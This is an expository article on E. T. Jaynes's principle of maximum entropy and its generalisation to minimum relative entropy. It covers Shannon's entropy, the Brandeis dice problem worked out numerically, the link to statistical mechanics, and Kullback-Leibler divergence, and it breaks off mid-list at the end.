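# Jaynes's principle of maximum entropy and its generalisation to minimum relative entropy

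## Probability as degree of belief, and Shannon's measure of uncertainty

The principle of maximum entropy is a rule for assigning probabilities when the available information does not determine them. The rule is to choose, from the assignments consistent with that information, the one with the greatest entropy, a measure of uncertainty that the mathematician Claude Shannon published in 1948 for the study of communication. The American physicist E. T. Jaynes proposed the rule in 1957, both as a new foundation for statistical mechanics (the part of physics that explains heat and gases by the behaviour of very many particles) and as a general principle of inference. A generalisation, the principle of minimum relative entropy, is a rule for revising existing beliefs as little as new information allows.

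Both rules concern what it is reasonable to believe, so they presuppose a particular view of what a probability is.

### Probability relative to information

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) distinguishes three concepts of probability. The first is physical and does not depend on what anyone thinks, such as the chance that a radium atom will decay within a given time. The second is a person's degree of confidence, for instance that it will rain in Canberra this week. The third is the support that evidence lends to a claim, as geological data support the claim that California will have a major earthquake this decade.

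Jaynes treated probabilities as degrees of belief determined by evidence. In *Prior Probabilities*, Jaynes (1968) held that a probability describes a state of knowledge, not something an experiment could measure. He also held that two people with the same relevant information should assign the same probabilities, whatever their personalities. He therefore disagreed with the "personalistic" school of the statistician Leonard Savage, which held that people with the same information could reasonably assign different probabilities.

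Suppose someone rolls an ordinary die under a cup. One onlooker glimpses enough to know that the score is even, and another sees nothing. The first should give a six the probability 1/3, and the second should give it 1/6. Each probability is correct given what that person knows.

In *Probability Theory*, Jaynes (1996) used a theorem that the physicist R. T. Cox published in 1946 to argue that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability. According to the theorem, if real numbers represent degrees of plausibility, and reasoning with them meets some elementary consistency requirements, then the numbers must follow the standard rules of probability. These rules apply to an *outcome space*, a list of mutually exclusive possibilities of which exactly one is true. A probability distribution gives each possibility a number that is not negative, the numbers add up to 1, and the probability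 of "this or that" is the sum of the separate probabilities.

These rules derive some probabilities from others, but they supply almost none to start from. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the axioms assign 1 to the whole outcome space and 0 to the impossible case, and otherwise leave the initial probabilities open. Jaynes considered the missing principles for assigning probabilities from incomplete information to be half of the theory that people need in practice.

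### Laplace's equally possible cases

The oldest principle for filling the gap comes from the classical theory of probability, and its best-known statement is by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*. Laplace thought the path of a single molecule of air was as strictly determined as the orbit of a planet, and that the only difference between them came from our ignorance. He concluded that probability "is relative, in part to this ignorance, in part to our knowledge."

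We may know that one of several events must happen but have no reason to expect one of them more than another. Laplace's method reduces the problem to equally possible cases, meaning cases about which we are equally undecided, and divides the number of favourable cases by the total number of cases. An even score with one die has probability 3/6. Two dice give 36 equally possible pairs, of which six add up to seven, so a total of seven has probability 6/36.

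The *principle of insufficient reason* is the rule that cases deserve equal probability when nothing favours any of them. The economist John Maynard Keynes, who criticised it, renamed it the principle of indifference in 1921, and both names are still used. Its answers depend on how one divides up the outcomes. For example, the totals of two dice, from 2 to 12, form eleven cases, but they are not equally probable. This difficulty is part of the problem of choosing a reference distribution.

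One complaint is that the principle itself may be circular. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks what being "equally uncertain" about some cases could mean, other than giving them equal probability. Jaynes's demand that the same information should lead to the same probabilities offers a way to avoid this circularity. Suppose that a person's information about a die does not distinguish between its faces. Swapping the labels "two" and "five" then leaves the information unchanged, so the person must assign the same probabilities after the swap as before it. This is possible only if two and five are equally probable. The same holds for every other pair of faces, so each face has probability 1/6. The symmetry in this argument is a feature of the stated information, and one can check it without already having any probabilities.

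The argument cannot guarantee that real information is ever so symmetrical. Most people know a good deal about coins from handling them, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy expresses doubt that anyone is entirely without evidence outside artificial examples.

### Knowing something, but too little

The principle of insufficient reason applies when the information gives no reason to think one outcome more probable than another. It does not determine the probabilities when the information favours some outcomes without settling by how much. Jaynes gave his best-known illustration in lectures at Brandeis University in 1962, and van Enk (2014) reproduces it in *The Brandeis Dice Problem & Statistical Mechanics*. Someone has thrown a die a very large number of times and reports only that the average score was 4.5, not the 3.5 expected of a fair die. The problem is to assign a probability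 to each face on the next throw.

The average enters the problem as an *expected value*: multiply each possible score by its probability and add the products. For a fair die the expected value is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6)/6 = 3.5, so equal probabilities contradict the report. Writing $p_1, \dots, p_6$ for the probabilities of the faces, the person in Jaynes's problem has two equations:

$$p_1 + p_2 + p_3 + p_4 + p_5 + p_6 = 1$$

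$$p_1 + 2p_2 + 3p_3 + 4p_4 + 5p_5 + 6p_6 = 4.5$$

Two equations cannot determine six unknowns. Putting probability 1/2 on four and 1/2 on five gives an expected value of 4.5, and so does putting 0.3 on one and 0.7 on six. Both choices seem unreasonable. The first makes it certain that the next throw will not be a six, on no evidence except a high average. But it is consistent with the laws of probability and the reported average.

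Some critics reject the step in this set-up that turns a reported average of past throws into an equation that the probabilities for the next throw must satisfy. Van Enk agrees with the philosophers Brian Skyrms and Jos Uffink that a Bayesian has no particular reason to take this step. Jaynes did take it, and the problem of choosing among the equation's many solutions arises only for someone who does the same.

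### Shannon's entropy

Jaynes was a graduate student of statistical mechanics when he came across Shannon's paper in the library at Princeton. According to Holmes, in *Jaynes and the Principle of Maximum Entropy*, he thought it the most important work by any scientist since the Dirac equation. It gave him a single number for how much uncertainty a distribution contains. For a distribution $p$ over $n$ outcomes, the entropy is

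$$H(p) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \ln p_i ,$$

where $\ln$ is the natural logarithm and an outcome of probability 0 contributes nothing to the sum. (Communication engineers mostly use logarithms to base 2 and measure in bits; one bit is 0.693 in natural units.)

We can read $-\ln p_i$ in the formula as the surprise of seeing outcome $i$. It is 0 for a certain outcome and grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. Entropy is then the expected surprise.

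Each side of a fair coin has surprise $\ln 2$, or 0.693, so the entropy is also 0.693. If a coin lands heads nine times in ten, heads has a surprise of 0.105 and tails a surprise of 2.303. The entropy is the average surprise, 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.325, which is less than half the fair coin's entropy. A fair die has entropy $\ln 6$, or 1.792, because there is more uncertainty among six equally likely outcomes than between two.

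Entropy is 0 when one outcome is certain. Among all distributions over $n$ outcomes, it is greatest when they are equally probable, where $H = \ln n$. Moving a tiny amount of probability $\varepsilon$ from outcome 1 to outcome 2 changes the entropy by approximately $\varepsilon \ln(p_1/p_2)$, which is positive whenever outcome 1 was the more probable. Entropy can therefore be raised as long as any two outcomes differ in probability. When only the list of outcomes is known, the most uncertain distribution is also the one that Laplace would have chosen.

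### Why this formula and not another

Plenty of formulas are small for lopsided distributions and large for even ones. Shannon arrived at his by laying down three conditions for any measure of uncertainty:

- Continuity: a very small change in the probabilities makes only a very small change in the measure.
- Growth: when all cases are equally likely, the measure rises with the number of cases.
- Additivity: if one splits a choice into successive stages, the uncertainty of the whole is the uncertainty of the opening stage plus that of each later stage, weighted by the probability of reaching it.

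He proved that every measure meeting the conditions is a positive constant times $-\sum p_i \ln p_i$. The constant only sets the unit.

Additivity, the requirement that the total uncertainty be the same whether one learns an outcome all at once or in stages, does the most to determine the formula. Suppose that tomorrow will be dry with probability 1/2, rainy with probability 1/3 and snowy with probability 1/6. The formula gives an entropy of 1.011. If one learns the weather in two stages, the first is whether the day will be dry or wet, an even choice with entropy 0.693. Half the time the answer is "wet", and one still has to learn whether to expect rain (now 2/3) or snow (1/3), a choice with entropy 0.637. The total is 0.693 + ½ × 0.637 = 1.011, as before.

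Other plausible measures fail the requirement that total uncertainty be the same whether one learns the outcome all at once or in stages. For example, one minus the sum of the squared probabilities is continuous and grows with the number of equally likely cases, but for the weather it gives 0.611 all at once and 0.722 in stages.

In outline, the proof starts from equally likely cases. A choice among 36 of them is the same as two successive choices among six, so by additivity it must carry twice the uncertainty. In general a choice among $s^m$ cases carries $m$ times the uncertainty of a choice among $s$. Of the measures that grow with the number of cases, only the logarithm (times a constant) behaves like this. Unequal probabilities then follow by a trick with tickets. Imagine six equally likely tickets, three marked "dry", two "rain" and one "snow". Drawing a ticket has uncertainty $\ln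 6$. One can also split the draw into learning the weather and then learning which ticket with that marking came up, so

$$\ln 6 = H + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln 3 + \tfrac{1}{3}\ln 2 + \tfrac{1}{6}\ln 1 .$$

Solving for $H$ gives 1.011 again. The same algebra with any whole numbers of tickets gives Shannon's formula for all rational probabilities, and continuity extends it to irrational ones.

Shannon relied little on this theorem and expected the measure to be justified by its consequences for communication. The theorem matters more to anyone who wants to use entropy as a guide to belief, but it is incomplete for that purpose. Its three conditions determine how to measure the uncertainty in a given distribution, but do not by themselves give a reason to prefer the distribution with the most uncertainty.

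### Constraints and testable information

Entropy can help to choose between distributions only once constraints have defined the set to choose from. A *constraint* is a condition that the probabilities must meet, most often a fixed expected value such as the 4.5 in the die problem. Not everything one learns can serve as a constraint. *Lectures on Probability, Entropy, and Statistical Physics* (2008) suggests a very broad definition of information, as whatever leads someone to change their beliefs. Jaynes needed a narrower one, and called information *testable* if, for any proposed distribution, a procedure can determine unambiguously whether the distribution agrees with it.

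Jaynes's examples concern an unknown quantity, θ. The statement "θ < 6" is testable because a distribution agrees with it exactly when it gives no probability to values of 6 or more. "There is at least a 90-percent probability that θ > 10" is also testable. A distribution with 93 per cent of its probability above 10 agrees with it, and one with 85 per cent does not. His third example is hearing that Jones was very pleased at the suggestion that θ might be greater than 100. Jaynes conceded that this is information, and that it might well be relevant if one respects Jones's judgement, but no procedure can decide whether a given distribution agrees with it. He left such cases to principles that others might one day discover.

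In this sense, information can be testable even if it is false or no experiment could check it. More than one distribution can also pass the same test. Jaynes remarked that it is unclear how the 90-per-cent statement could lead to any unique assignment, and the die's average does not determine one either, as a few candidates show.

| Probabilities for the next throw | Expected score | Agrees with 4.5? | Entropy |
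|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 on one, 0.7 on six | 4.5 | yes | 0.611 |
| 1/2 each on four and five | 4.5 | yes | 0.693 |
| 1/4 each on three, four, five and six | 4.5 | yes | 1.386 |
| 1/12 each on one to four, 1/3 each on five and six | 4.5 | yes | 1.561 |
| 1/6 on every face | 3.5 | no | 1.792 |

The distribution with entropy 1.561 leaves every face possible and favours the high ones, which is roughly what one might guess from the report. But it is not the most uncertain distribution with an expected score of 4.5. Moving 0.02 of probability from five to four and another 0.02 from five to six keeps the expected score the same and raises the entropy to 1.583.

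## Jaynes's principle of 1957 and how to calculate with it

In two 1957 papers, both called *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics*, Jaynes gave a reason to prefer the distribution with the most uncertainty, which Shannon's theorem does not provide. Rosenkrantz (1989) notes in the reprint *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics I (1957)* that the first paper began in 1951 as a private communication to the physicist George Uhlenbeck, whose support Jaynes hoped to win. According to Holmes, Jaynes worried in 1956 that Shannon's entropy had a bad name among physicists because it had led to no new results, and in the same year Shannon published a short piece, "The Bandwagon", that urged moderation in applying information theory to other fields.

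Jaynes called the distribution that the principle selects the "least biased" estimate the information allows, and "maximally noncommittal" about whatever the information leaves out. He used "biased" to describe a distribution that favours some outcomes without evidence, whereas the word's usual statistical meaning is that an estimate would be wrong on average over many samples.

### The argument, premise by premise

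The reasoning behind the principle has four premises:

1. The probabilities should agree with the information at hand.
2. Entropy measures how much information a distribution leaves missing.
3. A distribution with less entropy than the information permits therefore claims information that its user does not have.
4. Nobody should claim information they do not have.

It follows that one should choose the distribution with the greatest entropy that the information permits.

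The last premise is hard to dispute, and *Lectures on Probability, Entropy, and Statistical Physics* describes it as an ethical principle of intellectual honesty. The first premise is also plausible, although people can disagree about which equations a piece of information justifies, as they do about the reported average of the die.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise. The third follows only if entropy is the *only* correct measure of missing information, since another measure could rank the candidate distributions differently. *Incomplete descriptions and relevant entropies* simply takes it as natural that the more biased of two distributions carries more information. *Uncertain Reasoning Using Maximum Entropy Inference* (2013) is more cautious. It accepts that we should go beyond our information as little as possible, in the ordinary sense of "information", but objects that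 we cannot choose just any function to minimise and call its value the information. *Lectures on Probability, Entropy, and Statistical Physics* finds the same weakness in the argument. Shannon's three conditions are the best answer available at this stage, and someone who doubts that they are the right conditions for a guide to belief has no reason yet to accept the conclusion.

### Solving for the distribution

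Suppose the information fixes the expected values of $m$ quantities. Write $f_k(x_i)$ for the value of quantity $k$ in outcome $i$, and $F_k$ for its required expected value. The die has just one such quantity, the score, with $F = 4.5$. The problem is to make $H(p)$ as large as possible subject to

$$\sum_{i=1}^n p_i = 1, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^n p_i f_k(x_i) = F_k \quad (k = 1, \dots, m).$$

The usual way to find a maximum is to set each derivative to zero, but the constraints prevent us from varying one probability on its own. The standard remedy is the method of Lagrange multipliers: subtract each constraint from the entropy, multiplied by an unknown number, and then treat the probabilities as free. Kuić (2016), in *Maximum information entropy principle and the interpretation of probabilities in statistical mechanics*, writes the resulting function as

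$$I = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i - (\lambda_0 - 1)\Big(\sum_i p_i - 1\Big) - \sum_k \lambda_k \Big(\sum_i p_i f_k(x_i) - F_k\Big).$$

The first multiplier is $\lambda_0 - 1$ instead of $\lambda_0$ only to tidy the result. The derivative of $I$ with respect to $p_i$ is $-\ln p_i - \lambda_0 - \sum_k \lambda_k f_k(x_i)$. Setting it to zero gives

$$p_i = \frac{1}{Z} \exp\Big\{-\sum_k \lambda_k f_k(x_i)\Big\}, \qquad Z = e^{\lambda_0} = \sum_i \exp\Big\{-\sum_k \lambda_k f_k(x_i)\Big\}.$$

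Every solution therefore has the same exponential shape. The sum $Z$, which physicists call the *partition function*, makes the probabilities add up to 1. It also contains the expected values. Differentiating its logarithm with respect to $\lambda_k$ brings down a factor $-f_k(x_i)$ in each term, so

$$-\frac{\partial \ln Z}{\partial \lambda_k} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i f_k(x_i)\exp\Big\{-\sum_j \lambda_j f_j(x_i)\Big\} = \sum_i p_i f_k(x_i) = F_k .$$

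This reduces a problem with $n$ unknown probabilities to $m$ equations for $m$ unknown multipliers. The second derivatives of $\ln Z$ give the variance of each quantity, which measures how widely the quantity spreads around its expected value.

Substituting the solution into the entropy formula gives the maximum entropy, $H_{\max} = \ln Z + \sum_k \lambda_k F_k$. Kuić also shows that $\lambda_k = \partial H_{\max}/\partial F_k$, so each multiplier is the rate at which the maximum entropy changes with its required expected value.

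### Why there is only one answer

Derivatives of zero do not by themselves guarantee a maximum. Strimmer (2026), in *From Physics to Statistics*, avoids the multipliers altogether and relies on Gibbs' inequality, which holds for any two distributions $q$ and $p$:

$$-\sum_i q_i \ln p_i \;\ge\; -\sum_i q_i \ln q_i ,$$

with equality only when $q$ and $p$ are the same. In terms of surprise, if outcomes occur with probabilities $q$, then someone who believes $p$ should expect at least as much surprise as someone who believes $q$.

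Let $p$ be the exponential solution and $q$ any other distribution that meets the constraints. The surprise of outcome $i$ under $p$ is $\ln Z + \sum_k \lambda_k f_k(x_i)$. This depends on the outcome only through the quantities $f_k$, which have the same expected values $F_k$ under $q$ as under $p$. So the left-hand side of the inequality equals $\ln Z + \sum_k \lambda_k F_k$, which is the entropy of $p$. The right-hand side is the entropy of $q$, so $q$ has lower entropy than $p$.

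Uniqueness also has a geometrical reason, which is that entropy is strictly *concave*. Averaging two different distributions gives one whose entropy is greater than the average of their entropies. For example, one candidate for the die uses only faces one and six, and another uses only four and five. An equal mixture of them still has an expected score of 4.5, and its entropy is 1.345, about twice that of either. If two distributions tied for the greatest entropy, their mixture would also meet the constraints and would have greater entropy than either, so only one distribution can have the greatest entropy.

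This argument requires the mixture to meet the constraints, which it always does when the constraints fix expected values. Pressé, Ghosh and colleagues note in *Principles of maximum entropy and maximum caliber in statistical physics* (2013) that the maximum stays unique under any number of constraints that are linear in the probabilities, but that some nonlinear constraints allow several maxima.

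### The die with an average of 4.5

For the die, the exponential formula gives face $i$ a probability proportional to $e^{-\lambda i}$. With $r = e^{-\lambda}$, the probabilities are proportional to $r, r^2, \dots, r^6$, so each face is $r$ times as probable as the one before it.

One can see why the ratio must be constant without any calculus of multipliers. Take three neighbouring faces and move a tiny probability $\varepsilon$ from the middle one to each of the other two. The expected score stays the same, and the entropy changes by approximately

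$$\varepsilon \ln \frac{p_{\text{middle}}^2}{p_{\text{lower}}\, p_{\text{upper}}} .$$

If this is positive, the move raises the entropy, and if it is negative, the opposite move does. At maximum entropy the fraction must therefore equal 1, which means that the probability changes by the same ratio from the lower face to the middle one as from the middle one to the upper.

The requirement that the expected score be 4.5 determines $r$. It says that the sum of $(i - 4.5)\,r^i$ over the six faces is zero, which simplifies to

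$$3r^5 + r^4 - r^3 - 3r^2 - 5r - 7 = 0 .$$

The signs of the coefficients change only once, so the equation has exactly one positive solution, and trial and error will find it. The left-hand side is −2.65 at $r = 1.4$ and 3.22 at $r = 1.5$. At $r = 1.45$ it is 0.04, just above zero, and further trials give $r \approx 1.449$, so $\lambda \approx -0.371$. The powers of $r$ add up to $Z \approx 26.66$, and dividing each power by this sum gives the probabilities:

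| Face | one | two | three | four | five | six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.05435 | 0.07877 | 0.11416 | 0.16545 | 0.23977 | 0.34749 |

The entropy is $\ln 26.66 - 0.371 \times 4.5$, or about 1.6136. This is a little more than the 1.583 of the best candidate found by hand and less than the 1.792 of a fair die.

The multiplier, −0.371, is the rate at which the greatest attainable entropy changes with the reported average, so raising the average from 4.5 to 4.6 would lower that entropy by about 0.04. The variance is 2.30, so the next score has a standard deviation of about 1.5. The reported average makes high faces more likely, but it would be rash to bet heavily on any particular face.

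The calculated probabilities also depend strongly on the choice of entropy as the measure of uncertainty. Another measure, one minus the sum of the squared probabilities, fails Shannon's additivity condition, but it too is maximised by a single distribution among those with an expected score of 4.5. In that distribution, the probabilities rise in equal steps from 0.024 for a one to 0.310 for a six. Someone who trusted this measure could repeat Jaynes's argument word for word and give a one less than half the probability that Jaynes gave it, so deciding between the two results requires an argument for entropy in particular.

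### Uninformative, redundant and contradictory information

An average of 3.5 gives the uniform distribution, because setting $r = 1$ (so $\lambda = 0$) makes all six faces equally probable, with an expected score of 3.5. An average of 2.5 gives the same probabilities as 4.5 in reverse order, with a ratio of 1/1.449, or 0.690.

Information that repeats what one already knows also changes nothing. Suppose that a second report gives the average distance of the scores below six as 1.5. This is the first report in other words. Every distribution that agreed with the first agrees with the second, so the set to choose from is the same and so is the best member of it. (The multipliers do stop being unique, since one can shift some of the work from one constraint to the other without altering the probabilities. Kuić rules this out by assuming that the constraints are independent.)

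New information can also leave the maximum-entropy distribution unchanged. If we learned that 34.749 per cent of the throws had been sixes and added this as a constraint, it would rule out many distributions that had been allowed, but not the maximum-entropy distribution, which already satisfies it. A distribution with the greatest entropy in a set also has the greatest entropy in any subset that contains it, so it would still be the solution, and the multiplier for the new constraint would be zero.

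New information is more useful when the old solution does not satisfy it. The distribution for an average of 4.5 gives an even score a probability of 0.592. Suppose we also learn that exactly half of the throws were even. This constrains the expected value of a quantity that is 1 for even faces and 0 for odd ones, so the exponential formula now multiplies the probabilities of all the even faces by a common factor. Solving the two equations gives 0.058 each for one and two, 0.134 each for three and four, and 0.308 each for five and six. The entropy falls only from 1.614 to 1.594, although most of the probabilities change by several percentage points.

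If the information is contradictory, no distribution satisfies it. For example, no distribution over the faces of a die has an expected score of 7, and no value of $r$ produces one, because the expected score approaches 6 as $r$ grows but never exceeds it. An average of 4.5 is also impossible if no throw exceeded four. The principle provides no way to decide which of two conflicting reports to drop.

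The constraint can concern a different quantity from the one being predicted. In 1968 Jaynes considered an impurity atom that may sit at any of $n$ sites along a crystal. X-ray experiments show that the atom is moderately more likely to be at sites where $\cos(kx)$ is positive, and that the average of $\cos(kx)$ is 0.3. The maximum-entropy probability of site $x$ is then proportional to $\exp\{0.63\cos(kx)\}$. Jaynes used this distribution to estimate $\sin^2(kx)$, which determines how the atom reflects neutrons. The estimate was 0.48, almost the same as the 0.50 expected with no information, with a standard deviation of 0.35. With an average cosine of 0.95, the estimate would have been 0.09 with a standard deviation of 0.12. The standard deviation thus indicates how far to trust each prediction, and Jaynes concluded that the method gives reliable predictions only for quantities whose distribution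 has a sharp peak.

### Statistical mechanics as inference

Sharp peaks occur in physics, where Jaynes first applied the principle. A litre of gas has an enormous number of possible *microstates*, complete specifications of what every particle is doing, but an experimenter knows only a few bulk quantities such as its energy. Ludwig Boltzmann in the nineteenth century, and later J. Willard Gibbs, had already found probabilities for the microstates that give correct predictions, but physicists disagreed about why they work.

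Boltzmann maximised an entropy subject to a fixed number of particles and a fixed average energy, without following the path of any particle. As Pressé and colleagues recount, ignoring the paths was controversial, and justifying it seemed to require the *ergodic hypothesis*, which states that the average of a property over time, as a system moves through its microstates, equals its average over all the microstates weighted by their equilibrium probabilities. According to Kuić, the ergodic programme aims to derive the probabilities, understood as frequencies, from the equations of motion.

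Jaynes needed no equations of motion at this point. Take the microstates as the outcome space, write $E_i$ for the energy of microstate $i$, and let the only constraint be a known expected energy. The exponential formula immediately gives

$$p_i = \frac{1}{Z} e^{-\lambda E_i} .$$

This is the distribution that physicists call Gibbs's canonical distribution, provided that $\lambda$ is related to temperature in the right way. The link comes from splitting any small change in the expected energy $\sum_i p_i E_i$ into two parts. In $\sum_i p_i\,\delta E_i$ the energies of the microstates shift while their probabilities stay put, as when a piston compresses the gas, and this part is work. In $\sum_i E_i\,\delta p_i$ the probabilities shift among fixed energies, and this part is heat, $\delta Q$. The corresponding change in entropy is

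$$\delta H = -\sum_i \delta p_i \ln p_i = \lambda \sum_i E_i\,\delta p_i = \lambda\,\delta Q .$$

In thermodynamics, a body that slowly absorbs heat $\delta Q$ at temperature $T$ gains entropy $\delta Q / T$. The two expressions match if $\lambda = 1/kT$ and the thermodynamic entropy is $k$ times Shannon's. Boltzmann's constant $k$ converts between units of temperature and units of energy. If the expected number of particles is known as well as the expected energy, the same method gives Gibbs's distribution for a system that exchanges particles with its surroundings.

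For example, suppose that an atom has six states with energies of one to six units, and that its expected energy is 2.5 units. Its distribution is the same as that of the die with an average of 2.5, so each extra unit of energy multiplies a state's probability by 0.690. Since $\lambda = 1/kT$ is 0.371, $kT$ is about 2.7 units.

Jaynes pointed out in 1957 that the appearance of the same formula in both subjects proved nothing by itself. His papers made the stronger claim that the standard rules of calculation in statistical mechanics are rules of inference. On this view, physics has to supply a correct list of the microstates and their properties, and the rest is reasoning from incomplete information. Jaynes concluded that the theory needs neither ergodicity nor the traditional assumption that microstates of equal energy are equally probable.

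The claim about ergodicity is sound as far as the derivation goes, since no step in it involves time. The claim about equal probabilities is less convincing. Without constraints, the principle gives Laplace's equal probabilities for whatever outcomes are listed. The choice to list microstates rather than some coarser set of possibilities therefore replaces the traditional assumption, and it needs its own justification.

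### The physicists' objection

Many physicists thought that the approach confused the properties of a gas with somebody's opinion of it. One of them was Uhlenbeck, whom Jaynes had first hoped to persuade. Pressé and colleagues quote him as saying that entropy cannot measure ignorance, because people differ in how ignorant they are, whereas entropy is a definite quantity measurable with thermometers and calorimeters. In a 1985 book, the Denbighs made a similar point about heat capacity, the heat needed to warm a material by one degree. They argued that it is a measurable property of the material and must reflect more than our lack of knowledge.

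Jaynes replied that what makes a gas behave as it does is separate from what justifies a prediction about it. The particles obey the laws of mechanics whatever anyone knows. But someone who knows only the energy can still predict the pressure if nearly all the microstates consistent with that energy have nearly the same pressure. In 1968 Jaynes attributed the success of statistical mechanics to the very large number of microstates, which typically gives the distributions of the relevant quantities a relative width of about $10^{-12}$. For a single die the width is about a third of the expected score.

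Uhlenbeck's point about measurement can be answered with the formula for $H_{\max}$. Someone who knew the positions of a few thousand molecules would assign a distribution with lower entropy, but a calorimeter reading corresponds to the greatest entropy consistent with the measured energy and volume. This maximum is a function of those measurements, so everyone who describes the gas by them will calculate the same value. The same reasoning covers heat capacity. The second derivative of $\ln Z$ is the variance of the energy, so the heat capacity at fixed volume is that variance divided by $kT^2$. Anyone can calculate it from the energy levels and the temperature, and then check it in a laboratory.

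This answers the charge that the theory makes physical quantities depend on personal opinion. It does not guarantee that the predictions will be true, and Jaynes accepted this, writing in 1957 that the results are the best estimates available on the given information whether or not experiments agree with them. In 1968 he went further and argued that the principle is most useful when the observed distribution disagrees with the predicted one, since a mismatch shows that some relevant constraint is missing. This defence also weakens the support that physics can give to the principle. If a failed prediction counts against the information behind it and never against the rule, then a successful one is mainly evidence that the energy was the right information to use.

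## Relative entropy: starting from a prior instead of from ignorance

Jaynes's 1957 principle uses only a list of outcomes and a set of constraints, so it leaves out any probabilities someone already assigns to the outcomes. Suppose a game can end in a score of 1, 2 or 3, and a regular player gives these scores probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A trusted source then tells the player that the expected score is 2. Maximising entropy gives each score a probability of 1/3, the same as for someone who has never seen the game. Adding the earlier probabilities as constraints does not help, because they imply an expected score of 1.7, which contradicts the new information.

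### Length and volume

Plain entropy has another defect when a quantity can take any value in a range. Probabilities then come from a *density* $p(x)$, and the probability of a very short interval is its length times the density there. The obvious extension of Shannon's formula replaces the sum with an integral, $-\int p(x)\ln p(x)\,dx$.

Suppose we know only that the side $x$ of a cube is between 0 and 1 metre. Maximising the integral spreads the probability evenly over the possible sides, so the side has a 1/2 chance of being below half a metre. But we could equally have described the cube by its volume, $z = x^3$, which also lies between 0 and 1. Maximising the integral for $z$ spreads the probability evenly over the possible volumes. A side below half a metre is a volume below 1/8, so its probability is now 1/8, even though we have the same information about the cube.

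The conflict arises because a change of variable stretches some parts of the range more than others. The density of $z$ is the density of $x$ divided by $dz/dx$, so the integral for $z$ equals the integral for $x$ plus $\int p(x)\ln(dz/dx)\,dx$. This extra term depends on $p$, so it can change which density maximises the integral. The density that is even in the side scores 0 by side and −0.901 by volume, while the one that is even in the volume scores −0.432 by side and 0 by volume.

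Jaynes argued in 1968 that the integral was at fault, as it is "not the result of any derivation". Shannon's theorem covers only discrete outcomes, and Shannon had simply replaced the sum with an integral. Jaynes instead started from the discrete formula and took a limit.

Place $n$ points along the range. As $n$ grows, let the fraction of the points that fall in any interval approach the integral of some function $m(x)$ over that interval. Neighbouring points near $x$ are then about $1/(n\,m(x))$ apart, so a density $p$ gives the point $x_i$ a probability of about $p(x_i)/(n\,m(x_i))$. Putting these probabilities into Shannon's formula gives

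$$-\sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p(x_i)}{n\,m(x_i)} \;\approx\; \ln n - \int p(x) \ln\frac{p(x)}{m(x)}\,dx .$$

The term $\ln n$ grows without limit, but it is the same for every $p$, so it does not affect which density has the most entropy. Jaynes therefore dropped it and kept the rest.

The new formula gives consistent answers because a change of variable divides $p$ and $m$ by the same factor, which leaves their ratio unchanged. If the points are evenly spaced by side, then $m(x) = 1$, and the probability of a side below half a metre is 1/2 whether one calculates with sides or volumes. If they are evenly spaced by volume, then $m(x) = 3x^2$, and the probability is 1/8 either way.

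The formula does not determine how to space the points. Jaynes noted that if we know only the range of $x$, the maximum-entropy density is $m$ itself, apart from a constant factor. So $m$ has to express complete ignorance of $x$, and we need some other argument to choose it.

### The definition

Nothing in the formula requires the function under the logarithm to stand for ignorance. Let $q$ be any *reference distribution* over the outcomes. The relative entropy of $p$ from $q$ is

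$$D(p\|q) = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i},$$

with an integral in place of the sum for densities. Jaynes's formula is $-D(p\|m)$, so maximising it is the same as minimising relative entropy from $m$. The *principle of minimum relative entropy* is to choose, among the distributions that meet the constraints, the one with the least relative entropy from $q$. In the player's case, $q$ is the prior (0.5, 0.3, 0.2).

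If outcomes occur with probabilities $p$, relative entropy is the extra surprise, on average, of someone with beliefs $q$ compared with someone whose beliefs are $p$. It also measures how much information a piece of evidence gives. *Relative Entropy, Probabilistic Inference, and AI* (Shore, 1985) defines the information gained about one outcome as the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its old one. Averaging this with the new probabilities gives the relative entropy. For the onlooker who glimpsed that a die showed an even score, the probability of each even face rose from 1/6 to 1/3, so the glimpse gave $\ln 2 = 0.693$ nats of information, or one bit.

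An outcome with $p_i = 0$ contributes nothing to the sum. If $q_i = 0$ but $p_i$ is positive, the relative entropy is infinite, so any distribution with finite relative entropy gives zero probability to every outcome that has zero probability under the reference distribution.

When $q$ gives each of $n$ outcomes the probability $1/n$, the definition becomes

$$D(p\|\text{uniform}) = \sum_i p_i \ln p_i + \ln n = \ln n - H(p).$$

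Minimising relative entropy from a uniform reference therefore maximises entropy, so the 1957 principle is a special case of the newer one. For the die with an average of 4.5, the maximum-entropy distribution has a relative entropy of 1.792 − 1.614 = 0.178 from the uniform distribution. Caticha (2021), in *Entropy, Information, and the Updating of Probabilities*, concludes that all entropies are relative, even when the uniform reference is not mentioned.

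The two principles still have different purposes. According to Caticha, Jaynes designed maximum entropy to assign probabilities from a fixed underlying measure, not to revise an arbitrary prior. Revision needs a different justification, because the rule "claim no information that you do not have" doesn't help someone who already has information. Caticha proposes that beliefs should change only as much as the new information requires, since what people have learned in the past is valuable. This is plausible, but it does not settle how to measure the size of a change. Relative entropy is one possible measure, and using it here requires separate arguments, such as those from consistency axioms.

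### Where it came from, and its many names

Gibbs used the expression in 1902, but it became a standard tool through statistics. Kullback and Leibler (1951), in *On information and sufficiency*, generalised Shannon's definition of information from lists of outcomes to arbitrary spaces. They wanted to measure how well observations discriminate between two hypotheses. If one hypothesis gives an observation probability $p_i$ and the other gives it $q_i$, then $\ln(p_i/q_i)$ measures how strongly the observation favours the first. Relative entropy is the average of this quantity when the first hypothesis is true.

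In this role both distributions are given in advance. In his 1959 book *Information Theory and Statistics*, Solomon Kullback turned the measure into a method for choosing one of them. *Unification of Maximum Entropy and Bayesian Inference via Plausible Reasoning* (2011) traces the minimum relative entropy principle to page 37 of that book, where Kullback called it the principle of minimum discrimination information. The physicists Hobson and Cheng (1973) compared the measure with Shannon's. They found that it generalised Shannon's measure and avoided several of its drawbacks, and they took this as support for Jaynes.

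Shore lists cross-entropy, discrimination information, directed divergence, I-divergence and K-L number as other names for relative entropy. A few differences in usage can lead a reader to the wrong calculation:

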